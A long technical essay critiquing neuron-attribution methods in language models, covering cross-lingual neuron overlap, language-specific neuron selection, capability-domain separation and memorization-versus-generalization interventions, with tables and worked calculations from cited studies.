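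Only the best pairs of methods reached the overlap of more than 60 per cent that Fan and colleagues cite when summarising their result. The simplest method, Probeless, ranks units by the difference between their mean activation on a category and on other words. It shared up to 66 per cent of its top units with a probe that combines L1 and L2 penalties, and up to 55 per cent with an L1 probe. For parts of speech in BERT, no method had an average J with the other methods above 0.27. The lowest average was 0.086, for a method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations, while random selection gave 0.021.

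The agreement between Probeless and the sparse probes looks like the best evidence, because the methods seem so different. Fan and colleagues make this point themselves. But the methods have a mathematical connection. Consider a logistic probe with all its weights at zero, trained on equally many examples inside and outside the category, as in their experiments. The gradient of its average error with respect to the weight of unit i is

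−¼ × (mean of aᵢ inside the category − mean of aᵢ outside it)

Some agreement between an L1-penalized probe and Probeless follows from their formulas alone, whatever the units do in the model. The L1 penalty keeps every weight at zero until some gradient is larger than the penalty. As the researcher relaxes the penalty, the first unit to receive a weight is the one with the largest difference in means. Ignoring sign, this is also the top unit for Probeless. The two methods diverge once several units have weights, because each weight then depends on what the other units already contribute.

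Probeless and the sparse probe would also make the same mistakes. If nouns in the dataset tend to come late in the sentence, a unit that tracks position has a large difference in means and helps a probe predict the labels. The two methods would then agree on a unit that has nothing to do with nouns. Neither method tests whether the model uses the unit.

A consensus score depends, too, on which methods get a vote. Three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that ranks units differently. A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. The L1 probe had an average J of 0.240 with the five other methods. If someone added a seventh method that was almost a copy of it, with a J of 0.95, the average would rise to

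(5 × 0.240 + 0.95) / 6 = 0.36

and the L1 probe would overtake Probeless, which had the highest score of the original six at 0.269. Nobody would have learned anything new about the neurons.

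## Repeating the attribution in other languages

Translating a dataset is a good way to test an attribution because it keeps the problems and changes nearly all the words. A neuron that responds to the words "How many" can't explain why the neuron sets located on English and Thai prompts agree, since the Thai prompts don't contain those words. If the sets for arithmetic still overlap far more than expected by chance, the overlap must come from something that translation preserves, possibly the arithmetic.

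Neurons could also appear in both located sets because they respond to text that translation leaves unchanged. The problem "Tom has 17 apples and buys 25 more. How many does he have?" becomes "Tom hat 17 Äpfel und kauft 25 dazu. Wie viele hat er?" in German, with the same name, digits and question mark. A multiple-choice version would keep the letters A to D. Translated text also tends to keep some of the original's phrasing. A team can avoid much of this overlap by spelling out the numbers, changing the names and adding problems that German speakers wrote themselves.

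Translation may also change how well the model does the task. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) reports that the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B got 53.8 per cent of XNLI questions right in English but only 34.9 per cent in Turkish. XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33 per cent. Low overlap between English and Turkish could simply mean that the model can't do the task in Turkish. Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly in both languages wouldn't help much, because nearly all the correct Turkish answers could be lucky guesses.

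Datasets in different languages may not cover the same material either. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) used integrated gradients to locate 500 neurons per language for social stereotypes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the English and Chinese sets shared 30.6 per cent of their neurons, but the Chinese and Filipino sets shared only 12 per cent. The paper suggests that models encode bias differently in languages with little training data. However, the Filipino dataset covers only gender and sexuality, while the full study covers seven kinds of bias, including religion and age. Locating the Chinese neurons again using only gender and sexuality would show how much of the difference comes from the topics.

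### The same input in ten languages

Wang and colleagues used three kinds of task: XNLI, questions about the capitals of countries, and "knowledge editing", in which the prompt states a made-up fact and the model has to answer accordingly. For every input, they recorded which neurons had an activation above zero at the last token of the prompt in each language. They then divided the neurons into four types and set each type to zero in turn. These are the results for XNLI, with accuracy in per cent:

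| Neurons set to zero | Languages in which they are active | Share of all neurons | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 53.8 | 41.8 |
| All-shared | All | 9.85% | 16.7 | 3.5 |
| Partial-shared | At least two, but not all | 10.30% | 52.9 | 40.4 |
| Specific | Exactly one | 3.12% | 53.7 | 41.7 |
| Non-activated | None | 76.73% | 36.6 | 31.6 |
| Random | | 15% | 53.1 | 41.8 |
| Random | | 75% | 36.0 | 28.7 |

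In these two languages, only zeroing the all-shared neurons lowered accuracy much more than zeroing a similar number of random ones. In Llama 2 7B, zeroing the all-shared neurons lowered English accuracy from 59.1 to 3.0 per cent, while zeroing slightly more neurons at random lowered it only to 46.1 per cent. But zeroing that model's non-activated neurons also lowered accuracy much more than zeroing random ones in every language except English. In German, for example, zeroing them lowered accuracy from 47.6 to 13.8 per cent, while zeroing as many random neurons lowered it to 30.2 per cent.

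An accuracy of 3.5 per cent is far below chance, so the model must usually have stopped giving any of the three valid answers. The model evidently needs the all-shared neurons for something, but it may need them to produce a sensible answer at all rather than to compare two sentences. Knowing whether the all-shared neurons for XNLI are the same as those for knowledge editing would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Wang and colleagues don't report this.

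The random control gives weaker support for the attribution on knowledge editing. Zeroing a random 5 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy in Russian from 30.6 to 0.8 per cent, while zeroing the all-shared neurons lowered it to 1.9 per cent. In Russian and most other languages, zeroing a random 15 or 25 per cent gave almost the same result as zeroing 5 per cent. This suggests that something other than the number of neurons zeroed differed between these runs and the baseline.

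XNLI and knowledge editing had far more all-shared neurons than the questions about capitals, which had more partial-shared and specific ones. This may be a real difference between reasoning and recall, but it may also come from how the prompts end. The capital prompts come from a dataset with separate wordings for each language, so their last words differ. The knowledge editing template ends with "Answer:", and the XNLI template ends with the options "true", "false" and "inconclusive". Wang and colleagues examined only the last token, which was the same in every language if they left these words in English. In the main version of knowledge editing, only the question and answer changed language, while the made-up fact stayed in English.

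Related languages didn't consistently share more neurons. On the questions about capitals, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers, and on XNLI, German shared more with Russian than with French.

Wang and colleagues also found that the proportion of partial-shared neurons grew when they went from three languages to nine, and concluded that more languages encourage more sharing. Some of this growth follows from the definition, since a neuron that is active at random in a fifth of cases has a 10 per cent chance of being partial-shared among three languages and a 56 per cent chance among nine. Comparisons of sharing between studies therefore have to use the same number of languages.

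Almost no neuron kept its type across all the examples in a task. This criterion is strict, since a neuron fails it with a single exception among the 348 questions about capitals. Still, the result means that "language-shared" describes how a neuron behaves on a particular input, so a label based on one prompt may not hold for the next.

### Sharing across model generations

Newer models seem to share more between languages. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, including attention weights. They count a neuron as related to a language if removing it changes the model's output vector by at least a fixed amount on every sentence in a sample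 of 1,000 from the web in that language.

Shared neurons are related to all six languages. The exclusive neurons of a language are the rest of the neurons related to it, so a neuron that matters for five of the six languages counts as "exclusive" for each of the five. The shared-neuron ratio is

ratio = number of shared neurons / average number of exclusive neurons per language

Shared and exclusive neurons each made up roughly 0.3 per cent of a model. Within a series of similarly sized models, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose with each generation. It also rose with performance on translated exam questions and mathematics problems, with an average correlation of 0.92. Three unrelated points would show a correlation that high about one time in eight, but the same trend appeared in several series, which is less likely to be chance.

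Chen and colleagues then compared the importance of the two groups. They measured how much perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, increased when they removed each group:

importance = (increase without shared neurons / number of shared neurons) / (increase without exclusive neurons / number of exclusive neurons)

In older models, such as LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 series, the shared and exclusive groups were about equally important per neuron. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones. Removing random neurons barely changed perplexity.

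The size of this change is partly due to the perplexity scale. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error (the negative log probability per token). Suppose the error is 2 in the intact model, 5 without the exclusive neurons and 10 without equally many shared ones. Removing the shared neurons then increases the error 2.7 times as much as removing the exclusive ones, but it increases perplexity 156 times as much. The direction of the trend doesn't depend on the scale, though, and the trend is probably real.

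The paper interprets the shared neurons of recent models as "language-agnostic" neurons that support abstract thought. This goes well beyond the evidence. The web sentences were not translations of each other, so the only thing the six samples certainly had in common was that they were text. A neuron whose steady activation is necessary for processing any text, like the one Yavuz found, would count as shared and be very important. The results would look much the same if newer models depended more on such neurons.

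Chen and colleagues applied one method to 20 models and found different amounts of sharing between languages, so a cross-language score depends on the model as well as the attribution. A low score can be correct if the model uses different neurons for Thai and English. Two attribution methods can therefore be compared only on the same model, and split-half agreement within each language is needed to distinguish differences between languages from noise.

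Overlap can change as a single model trains. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) located neurons for 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", in copies of the small multilingual model BLOOM-560M saved at different points in its training. They machine-translated English Wikipedia sentences with and without each concept, then ranked neurons by how well their highest activation in a sentence predicted whether the concept was present.

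By the end of training, a concept's top 500 neurons in one language and its top 500 in another had roughly 83 neurons in common, about a sixth of each set. Two random sets of that size would share two or three. The overlap was smaller early in training, although the researchers, method and sentences were the same.

Names and other words that stay the same in translation probably explain part of this overlap. Languages in the Latin alphabet generally agreed more with one another than with languages in other scripts. But the overlap was highest in the middle layers, from 10 to 17, rather than the first few, where similar spellings should matter most. Four languages of southern India, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, also agreed closely despite their different scripts.

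### Spanish neurons and English text

After measuring the overlap, Riemenschneider and Frank ran a stronger test. If neurons located using Spanish sentences about earthquakes represent earthquakes in general, activating them should make the model write about earthquakes even in English.

For each of the 200 concepts, the researchers set the top 500 neurons to their median activation on Spanish sentences that contained the concept, then generated 100 texts. The only prompt was the marker that begins every text, which didn't specify a language or subject. The model from step 10,000 of training wrote mostly in Spanish. By step 400,000 it wrote mostly in English, and when the earthquake neurons were set, it produced the sentence "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday."

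This is better evidence than overlap because it tests what the neurons do. Two sets of located neurons can overlap because of shared names or always-on neurons, but neither cause would make the model generate text about earthquakes. Like other transfer tests, it also works if the model has redundant neurons.

The switch to English is limited evidence, because the model may well write mostly English without any intervention. English was the most common language in its training data, and the main text gives no figures for output without intervention. The result does suggest that the Spanish neurons no longer forced the model to write Spanish. The evidence on whether they carried the concept is the content of a few example texts. One text from earthquake neurons located in Chinese says that there is no obvious risk to the city and its infrastructure, but doesn't mention an earthquake.

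A quantitative version would be easy to run. Someone who doesn't know which neurons were active could read each text and choose the concept from a list of ten. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, and texts from the unmodified model would give a second baseline.

### Shared neurons, different answers

Even when the located neurons are the same in two languages, the model may behave differently. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model correctly answered Washington in English but answered Toronto in Italian.

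They used attribution patching to find the neurons and attention heads behind such answers, then traced back to the earlier components that influenced them. They found many of the same neurons across languages, including one that responds to mentions of the United States and another that is active just before the word "Washington". Seven of the ten most important attention heads were also the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. But the heads had different effects. One head that led to the "America" neurons on the English question led to the "Canada" neurons on the Italian one.

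When Sun and colleagues amplified the America neurons and suppressed the Canada neurons, the model answered "Washington" in Italian too. They conclude that the model has the knowledge in both languages but fails to retrieve it in Italian. The intervention shows only that the America neurons can produce "Washington" in an Italian sentence, because the researchers supplied the missing step, that Anna Faris is American. Amplifying the same neurons might have produced "Washington" for a Canadian actress as well.

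Their attempt at a repair gives mixed support to the idea of a shared fault in attention. Training only the 40 most important attention heads, on 2,000 Japanese examples, raised average accuracy over eight languages from 15.3 to 18.6 per cent. Accuracy rose in languages other than Japanese, which fits that idea. However, training 100 heads from the bottom of the ranking raised the average to 17.6 per cent, a gain about two thirds as large. The unmodified model also answered only 23.0 per cent of the questions correctly in English, so most of its failures on them aren't failures of translation.

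The example shows why cohesive neurons need not mean consistent behaviour. An attribution restricted to feed-forward neurons leaves out the attention heads that help determine which neurons become active. The overlap between languages can also depend on which answer the researcher scores. On the Italian question, attributing "Washington" would probably select the America neurons, while attributing the model's actual answer would probably select the Canada neurons. A study that always scores the correct answer could therefore report high cohesiveness for a model that gets the question wrong in half the languages.

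### When a neuron counts as language-specific

Researchers also look for the opposite of shared neurons, those that serve a single language. A widely used method called LAPE (language activation probability entropy) calculates how often each neuron is active in each language. It scales these frequencies so that they add up to 1 and takes their entropy,

entropy = − Σ pₗ log pₗ

where pₗ is the scaled frequency for language l. A neuron that is active almost only on Vietnamese text has a low entropy and counts as specific to Vietnamese.

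Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that a neuron may be active mainly in one language without being necessary for it. Their alternative starts from the model's output and works backwards through the layers, dividing the output score among the neurons that contributed to it. This gives each neuron a relevance on every input. They select neurons whose relevance has a high kurtosis in one language and a low kurtosis in the others. Kurtosis is high when most values are close to the average and a few are extreme:

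kurtosis = mean of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance on an input, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Finally, they set the selected neurons to zero and check whether performance falls most in the intended language.

Only this last step tests whether the neurons are necessary. Kurtosis stays the same if every relevance value is divided by 100, so a neuron that hardly affects the output can still have a high score.

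Le and Li compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B, using a different multiple-choice benchmark for each language. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Neurons set to zero | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
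| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, as many as CRANE's Chinese set | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

The two criteria clearly select different neurons for Vietnamese. Removing LAPE's set slightly improved performance in Vietnamese, while removing CRANE's lowered it by 15 points. Le and Li don't report how many neurons the sets have in common, so the only evidence of the difference is the effect of removing them.

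Gamboa and colleagues found a similar gap for social bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the neurons selected by integrated gradients lowered a bias score from 0.47 to 0.07, while zeroing those selected by an adapted version of LAPE lowered it to 0.38. However, the integrated-gradients neurons weren't specific to bias, since zeroing them also lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions from 53.5 to 43.2 per cent.

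CRANE's neurons have more effect than LAPE's, but they are not very specific to a language. Removing the Chinese set harmed Chinese less than removing random neurons did, and less than it harmed either of the other languages. Removing the English set lowered accuracy most in English, by 11 points, but the model's accuracy was also higher in English to begin with. All three benchmarks have four options per question, so guessing gives 25 per cent. As a share of the model's lead over guessing, the loss from removing the English set was smallest in English, at 53 per cent, compared with 69 per cent in Chinese and 75 per cent in Vietnamese.

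The Vietnamese neuron set is the strongest evidence for CRANE, because removing it eliminated the whole lead over guessing in Vietnamese but only about half of it in English. But the Vietnamese benchmark tests reading comprehension, while the English and Chinese ones are mostly exam questions that require knowledge. Removing neurons that help find answers in a passage, whatever its language, would produce the same pattern. Belebele exists in more than 100 languages, including English and Chinese, so Le and Li could have used the same passages and questions for all three languages.

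## Comparing the neurons found for different and opposing capabilities

Always-on neurons can recur across datasets and languages, so researchers also compare the sets of neurons found for different capabilities. Low overlap between these sets is weaker evidence when the prompts also differ in other ways.

Tests of unrelated capabilities, such as doing sums and judging how people feel, usually differ in wording, format and kind of answer, and any of these differences could explain why different neurons are found. Closely related capabilities, such as addition and multiplication, leave fewer alternative explanations, but they probably share some neurons, so nobody knows how low the overlap should be. The strictest comparison is between opposing capabilities on nearly identical inputs. For example, a model might recite a memorised answer to one prompt but work out the answer when the same sentences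 are reordered. Topic and format can't explain why the neurons differ between those two cases.

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) ranked neurons by how well their activations predict a task's labels, and found that similar tasks give similar rankings.

Sets with no neuron in common sound like the best possible evidence of separation, but small sets are often disjoint by chance. In July 2026, a study of planning in language models reported two sets of 50 neurons, out of 5,120, that did not overlap at all. For two random sets of this size, the probability of no overlap is

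C(5070, 50) / C(5120, 50) ≈ 0.61

so the result is what one should expect even if both sets were noise. It would be informative only if repeated attributions for the same capability shared many of their 50 neurons.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In August 2026, Han and colleagues published a much larger comparison to find out whether language models are divided by function in the same way as human brains, which have distinct networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people's minds and reasoning about physical objects. They assigned each of their 46 tasks to one of these domains. For many of the tasks, the assignment is a hypothesis, because nobody has tested those tasks directly against human brain activity.

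The experiments used six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of paired problems, which attribution patching needs. In one physical task, someone points a flashlight either at rough charcoal, which absorbs the light, or at a shiny knife blade, which reflects it. In one social task, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how he feels. The experiments included only pairs where the model got both versions right, and left out any task where it did so for less than 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would get both versions right for 25 per cent of pairs.

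They then applied attribution patching at the last token before the answer and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons with positive scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task. The table gives the average Jaccard index in per cent:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
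| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9 | 3.0 |

The difference was significant in every domain and in each of the six models. A clustering algorithm without access to the domain labels also sorted the tasks into four groups that closely matched the domains (an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance).

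The neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so depth doesn't explain the separation between them. Only the language tasks had many neurons in the early layers, which may explain some of the very low overlap between language and the other capabilities.

The average overlap of 12.9 per cent within domains comes mostly from formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 pairs. Some of these tasks are very similar, such as "132 − 129 =" and the same kind of problem written in words. Weighting every domain equally would lower the average only slightly, to 11.4 per cent.

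### Disrupting one task with another task's neurons

Han and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They ran the model on one task and replaced the activations of neurons located for another task with the values those neurons have on the altered problem. For example, the input might be about charcoal while the subtraction neurons are set to the activations they would have for the knife blade. If those neurons affect the choice between "absorbs" and "reflects", the answer may change.

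Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they weren't. The results differ considerably between domains:

| Neurons located for | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss in this domain from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
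| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The weighting matters more here. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average loss within domains from 25.9 points to 19.1. The evidence is strongest for language and weakest for social reasoning, where neurons from other domains did almost half as much damage as social ones and neither comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15).

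Values from the altered problem are also an unusually harmful replacement, because they push the model towards the wrong answer instead of merely removing information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers compared this with two more neutral kinds of ablation. The losses within each domain were much smaller:

| Neurons located for | Value on the altered problem | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
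| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The neutral ablations lowered scores on tasks in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the effects are still specific. But ablating the "physical reasoning neurons" lowered the model's score by only 1.8 points, so the model can evidently do most of its physical reasoning without them. The results support the claim that these neurons influence answers in one domain more than in others, but they are much weaker evidence that the model needs them.

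Han and colleagues asked the same model how a rubber band left in a hot car for days would differ from a fresh one. With the language neurons set to zero, the model correctly said that the old band would pull back less strongly, but it made grammatical mistakes. With the physical reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but claimed that the old band would return more closely to its original length. This contrast comes from only one question, and the effects were visible only when they used the top 5 per cent of neurons. In their main ablation test on this model, sets of that size were far less specific, lowering accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by about 17 points outside it.

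### What the controls exclude

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings, so the neurons found within a domain might reflect similar wording rather than a shared capability. Attribution patching rules out much of this effect because neurons that respond only to wording shared by both versions of a problem score zero, as do always-on neurons.

The design doesn't exclude the possibility that the formal tasks share neurons because their answers take the same form. Most of these tasks have numbers as answers, whether the question is a sum, a Python loop or a missing number in a sequence. Neurons that promote particular numbers, like the one Nikankin and colleagues found for results between 150 and 180, would have high scores on many of them. Replacing those neurons' activations would change the answers to both sums and programs, but would have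 little effect on a choice between "absorbs" and "reflects". Both the overlap and the ablation results could then look modular even if the model used entirely different neurons to do arithmetic and to run programs.

Shared templates could have a similar effect. In seven of the nine physical tasks, the model is given two labelled examples and has to label a new case. Neurons that match the new case to one of the two examples would be useful in all seven, whatever the examples are about.

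In one of two controls, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2, a small model (124 million parameters) that can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. Tasks within a domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of significance (p = 0.05). They conclude that the four-domain structure depends on the model's ability to solve the tasks and is not a property of the datasets.

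That inference is too strong, because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a problem. A model that doesn't respond to the difference between charcoal and a knife blade uses neither reasoning neurons nor neurons that turn the result into an answer. The control therefore can't show which kind produces the overlap in larger models. GPT-2 also has only 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so with the same cutoff its sets would contain about 37 neurons, which would make the overlaps very noisy.

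The effect in GPT-2 is also closer to that in the large models than the paper suggests when it calls it "an order of magnitude weaker". The gap between the two kinds of overlap was 0.37 standard deviations for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models. Without the formal tasks, GPT-2's ratio was 4.1, within the large models' range of 3.5 to 5.9.

The other control measures how similar the prompts for each pair of tasks are, and asks whether being in the same domain still predicts overlap:

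overlap = β × (1 if same domain, otherwise 0) + γ × prompt similarity + constant

Han and colleagues tried four measures of similarity. The coefficient β was 0.38 with a measure based on shared words, 0.47 with averaged word vectors, 0.42 with the input vectors of Qwen2.5-32B, and 0.14 with SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. All four coefficients were significant, so similarity as measured here can't explain the whole effect.

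However, the result with SBERT deserves the most weight. SBERT similarity was the best of the four measures at recovering the domains by itself, and controlling for it left an effect only about a third as large as controlling for the others did. A better measure of similarity might leave an even smaller effect. The measures also compare only the prompts, so they don't control for similarities between the answers, such as most formal tasks ending in a number.

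The existing tasks would allow a better test, along the lines that Campbell and Fiske proposed. Three of the social tasks use two labelled examples, as seven of the physical tasks do, which gives 21 pairs with a similar format but different domains. The other two physical tasks ask which of two objects is, for instance, easier to stack. Pairing these with the seven gives 14 pairs with the same domain but different formats. If the neurons overlap more in the 14 pairs than in the 21, format isn't the main cause of the overlap. A physical question with a number as its answer, such as how many of five objects would float, could be used to test the effect of answer type in the same way.

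### Related capabilities that share units

Grammar is a good test of closely related capabilities because linguists have already divided it into many narrow rules. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, using 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. Their units are coordinates of a layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. They selected the 1 per cent of units whose activations were most reliably larger in magnitude on the grammatical sentences.

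The study provides a low and a high reference point for its overlaps. Two random sets would share 1 per cent of their units, while sets from two halves of the same data shared between 63 and 95 per cent, depending on the phenomenon. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also took only the grammatical sentences for a phenomenon and randomly labelled half of them as ungrammatical. This kept the sentence templates but removed the difference in grammar, and the overlap between sets from the two halves of the data dropped to 1.03 per cent. Units that respond to the templates or have large activations therefore can't explain the high agreement.

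They then compared phenomena within and between the categories that linguists use. These are some of the average overlaps in per cent:

| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement ("this hat", "these hats") | 68.9 | 10.1 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Pronoun agreement ("Katherine … herself") | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Quantifiers | 2.1 | 3.0 |
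| Irregular forms | 4.3 | 5.7 |

The attribution for each phenomenon was stable when repeated, so noise doesn't explain the low overlap among quantifier rules. The models seem to handle these rules with largely different units, so the linguistic category "quantifiers" may not match how the models process them. By contrast, the phenomena in the three types of agreement share many units. They also have the highest overlaps with other categories, which fits the conclusion that all agreement draws partly on the same units.

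The highest overlap, 86 per cent, was between two versions of determiner–noun agreement that differ only in whether the determiner or the noun changes, so it is closer to repeating an attribution than to comparing two capabilities. Setting the units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the average loss varied by model, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Google's Gemma.

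These results help interpret the 9.9 per cent overlap within the language domain in the comparison of 46 tasks. Six of the eight language tasks come from the same collection of sentences, and four of those six test whether a noun agrees in number with a determiner or a verb. The overlap may therefore be largely due to grammatical number, and a broader selection of language tasks might overlap less.

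A neuron shared by two capabilities may not do the same thing for both. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), even the most important neurons for a concept also respond to other concepts, often at different levels of activation.

### Reciting and inferring from nearly the same prompt

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, compared two opposing capabilities, generalization and memorization, using prompts where each leads to a different answer. They trained models on short lists of facts such as "Rose is eagle. Rose is crimson. Vicky is eagle." and asked what colour Vicky is. The intended inference is that Vicky, like the other eagle, is crimson, and this answer counts as generalization. But the training data also associated names with particular colours, so the model might have learned to answer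 "red" whenever it saw Vicky, which counts as memorization.

In a second task, the models added four numbers. When the last two numbers were one of ten particular pairs, such as 91 and 497, the training data gave a random code as the answer instead of the sum.

The researchers stopped training when the models showed both behaviours. They then changed the order of the facts, or swapped the first two numbers, and kept the cases where this made the model switch between memorization and generalization. This gave them 6,500 to 80,000 pairs of prompts per experiment. Both prompts in a pair contain the same words or numbers and have the same correct answer, so topic, vocabulary and format can't explain a difference in activation.

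Huang and colleagues report that memorization and generalization activate "distinct neuron subsets". Their method doesn't produce two subsets, though. It calculates the correlation between each unit's activation and the behaviour, then ranks the units by the size of that correlation, ignoring its sign. (The units are again coordinates of a layer's output.) The top of this ranking is a single set of units that differ between the two behaviours. To change the model's behaviour, the researchers shift these units by an amount proportional to the average difference:

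hᵢ → hᵢ + α × sign(ρᵢ) × |dᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the unit's value, ρᵢ its correlation with the target behaviour, dᵢ the difference between its averages for the two behaviours, and α the strength of the intervention. If a unit averages 2 during memorization and 5 during generalization, raising it favours generalization and lowering it favours memorization. There are no separate sets of units for the two behaviours, so their overlap can't be calculated. The result is equally compatible with shared units that switch between the behaviours and with separate groups.

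The interventions do show that the units matter. These are the percentages of cases in which the model, Llama 3.2 3B, switched to the intended behaviour:

| Units located on | Tested on | Memorization to generalization | Generalization to memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of facts | Lists of facts | 65.9 | 50.9 |
| Addition | Addition | 92.3 | 66.7 |
| Addition | Lists of facts | 65.9 | 22.8 |
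| Lists of facts | Addition | 15.4 | 9.3 |

When the researchers retrained the model's adapter (a small set of added weights) with a new random seed, the units also worked, with success rates of 55 to 77 per cent. They transferred much less reliably between tasks. Units located on lists of facts mostly left the model's behaviour on addition unchanged, which suggests that they don't control memorization in general.

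The comparison with random units makes the results look better than they are. Random shifts never produced either behaviour (every output was classed as "other"), apparently because they broke the model. Huang and colleagues drew these shifts uniformly from a range as wide as the largest shift in the real intervention, so a typical random shift may well have been much bigger than a typical real one. A fairer control would apply the real shifts to randomly chosen units.

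The two behaviours produce different answers to nearly identical prompts. In the addition task, memorization means writing a code and generalization means writing a number. Units that prepare the model to write a code would differ strongly between the behaviours, especially in late layers, where the largest differences appeared. The lists of facts are a better test because both answers are colours, but the order of the facts could still matter. If the model infers correctly more often when the relevant fact comes last, units that track that fact's position would also correlate with the behaviour. Comparing cases in which the same reordering did and didn't change the behaviour would help rule this out.

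### A direction without a set of neurons

A model can keep two capabilities apart without using different neurons for them. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, didn't look for neurons at all. They collected questions that need reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and questions that need memory, such as the capital of the USA. For each layer they calculated

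r = mean of h over reasoning questions − mean of h over memory questions

where h is the vector of activations at the last token of the question. The result is a direction that gives some weight to practically every coordinate. A question's position along this direction is a single number, which tends to be positive for reasoning and negative for memory.

Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 1, how much reasoning each question in the MMLU-Pro benchmark requires. In Llama 3 8B, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the questions' positions along the direction. This correlation is more informative than the existence of the direction, because any two groups of questions have a difference in means. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the boundary. The researchers also report that moving the activations towards the appropriate end of the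 direction improved performance on both kinds of question.

The inputs used to compare these opposing capabilities are not closely matched. The reasoning questions include mathematical word problems, and the memory questions include short factual questions and Chinese questions on the humanities. Hong and colleagues argue that one direction separates the groups across formats, subjects and languages, which makes some superficial explanations less likely. But reasoning questions probably contain more numbers and longer descriptions in all these settings. A direction that tracked how mathematical a question looks might also correlate well with GPT-4o's ratings.

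Even if the direction r is real, the overlap between "reasoning neurons" and "memory neurons" depends on whether neurons are ranked by absolute or signed scores. Ranking by absolute value selects the same 100 coordinates of r for both capabilities, so separability is 0. Ranking by signed value selects the 100 most positive coordinates for reasoning and the 100 most negative for memory. These sets can't overlap, so separability is 1.

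### Separation built into the selection

NeuronLLM, the method of Li and colleagues, ranks neurons for a task by signed score. Its 100 "good" and 100 "bad" neurons come from opposite ends of this ranking, so the two sets cannot overlap. The method also discards any neuron that ranks among the 5,000 best on one example and the 5,000 worst on another, which removes the neurons that would show that one neuron can play both roles.

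The real test is therefore the intervention. To make a model worse, Li and colleagues set good neurons to zero and double bad ones. To make it better, they do the opposite. They always change 100 neurons in total. The table gives the average fall in accuracy over four tasks, as a percentage of the original accuracy:

| Model | Good neurons only | Bad neurons only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
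| Llama 2 7B | 42.1 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
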